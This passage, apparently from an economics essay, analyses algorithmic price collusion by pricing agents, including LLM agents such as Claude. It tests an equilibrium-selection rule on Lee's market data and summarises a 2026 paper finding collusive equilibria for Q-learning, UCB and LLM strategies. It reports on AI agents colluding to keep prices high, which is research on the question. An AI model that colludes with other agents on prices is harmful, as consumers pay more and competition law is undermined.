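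Equilibrium selection would make some testable predictions if researchers fixed the selection rule before running the experiment. Lee's data allow a crude test of one such rule, that a mixed market's Δ will be the average of its models' Δs in single-model markets. The rule's predictions for the seven mixed markets are off by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.33 if we predict 0.40, the single-model average, for every market. So knowing the models helps, but the rule predicts 0.40 for the market with all four, where Δ was 0.02. The rule is also purely empirical, since the theory of repeated games doesn't predict how a particular model such as Claude will behave.

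Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, treat the choice of pricing strategy as a game in which each firm picks a type of pretrained policy and a rule for adapting it during play. They then look for equilibria, meaning combinations from which neither firm would want to switch. When costs are equal, Q-learning, UCB and LLM strategies each have at least one equilibrium with a collusive outcome. With Q-learning, unequal costs make collusion much rarer once firms choose their strategies rationally. Researchers could test this prediction on LLM agents, and it doesn't depend on δ. But the equal-cost result doesn't show which equilibrium firms will reach. Luo and colleagues also found no evidence of credible threats between their pretrained policies, although the folk theorem relies on such threats to sustain high prices.
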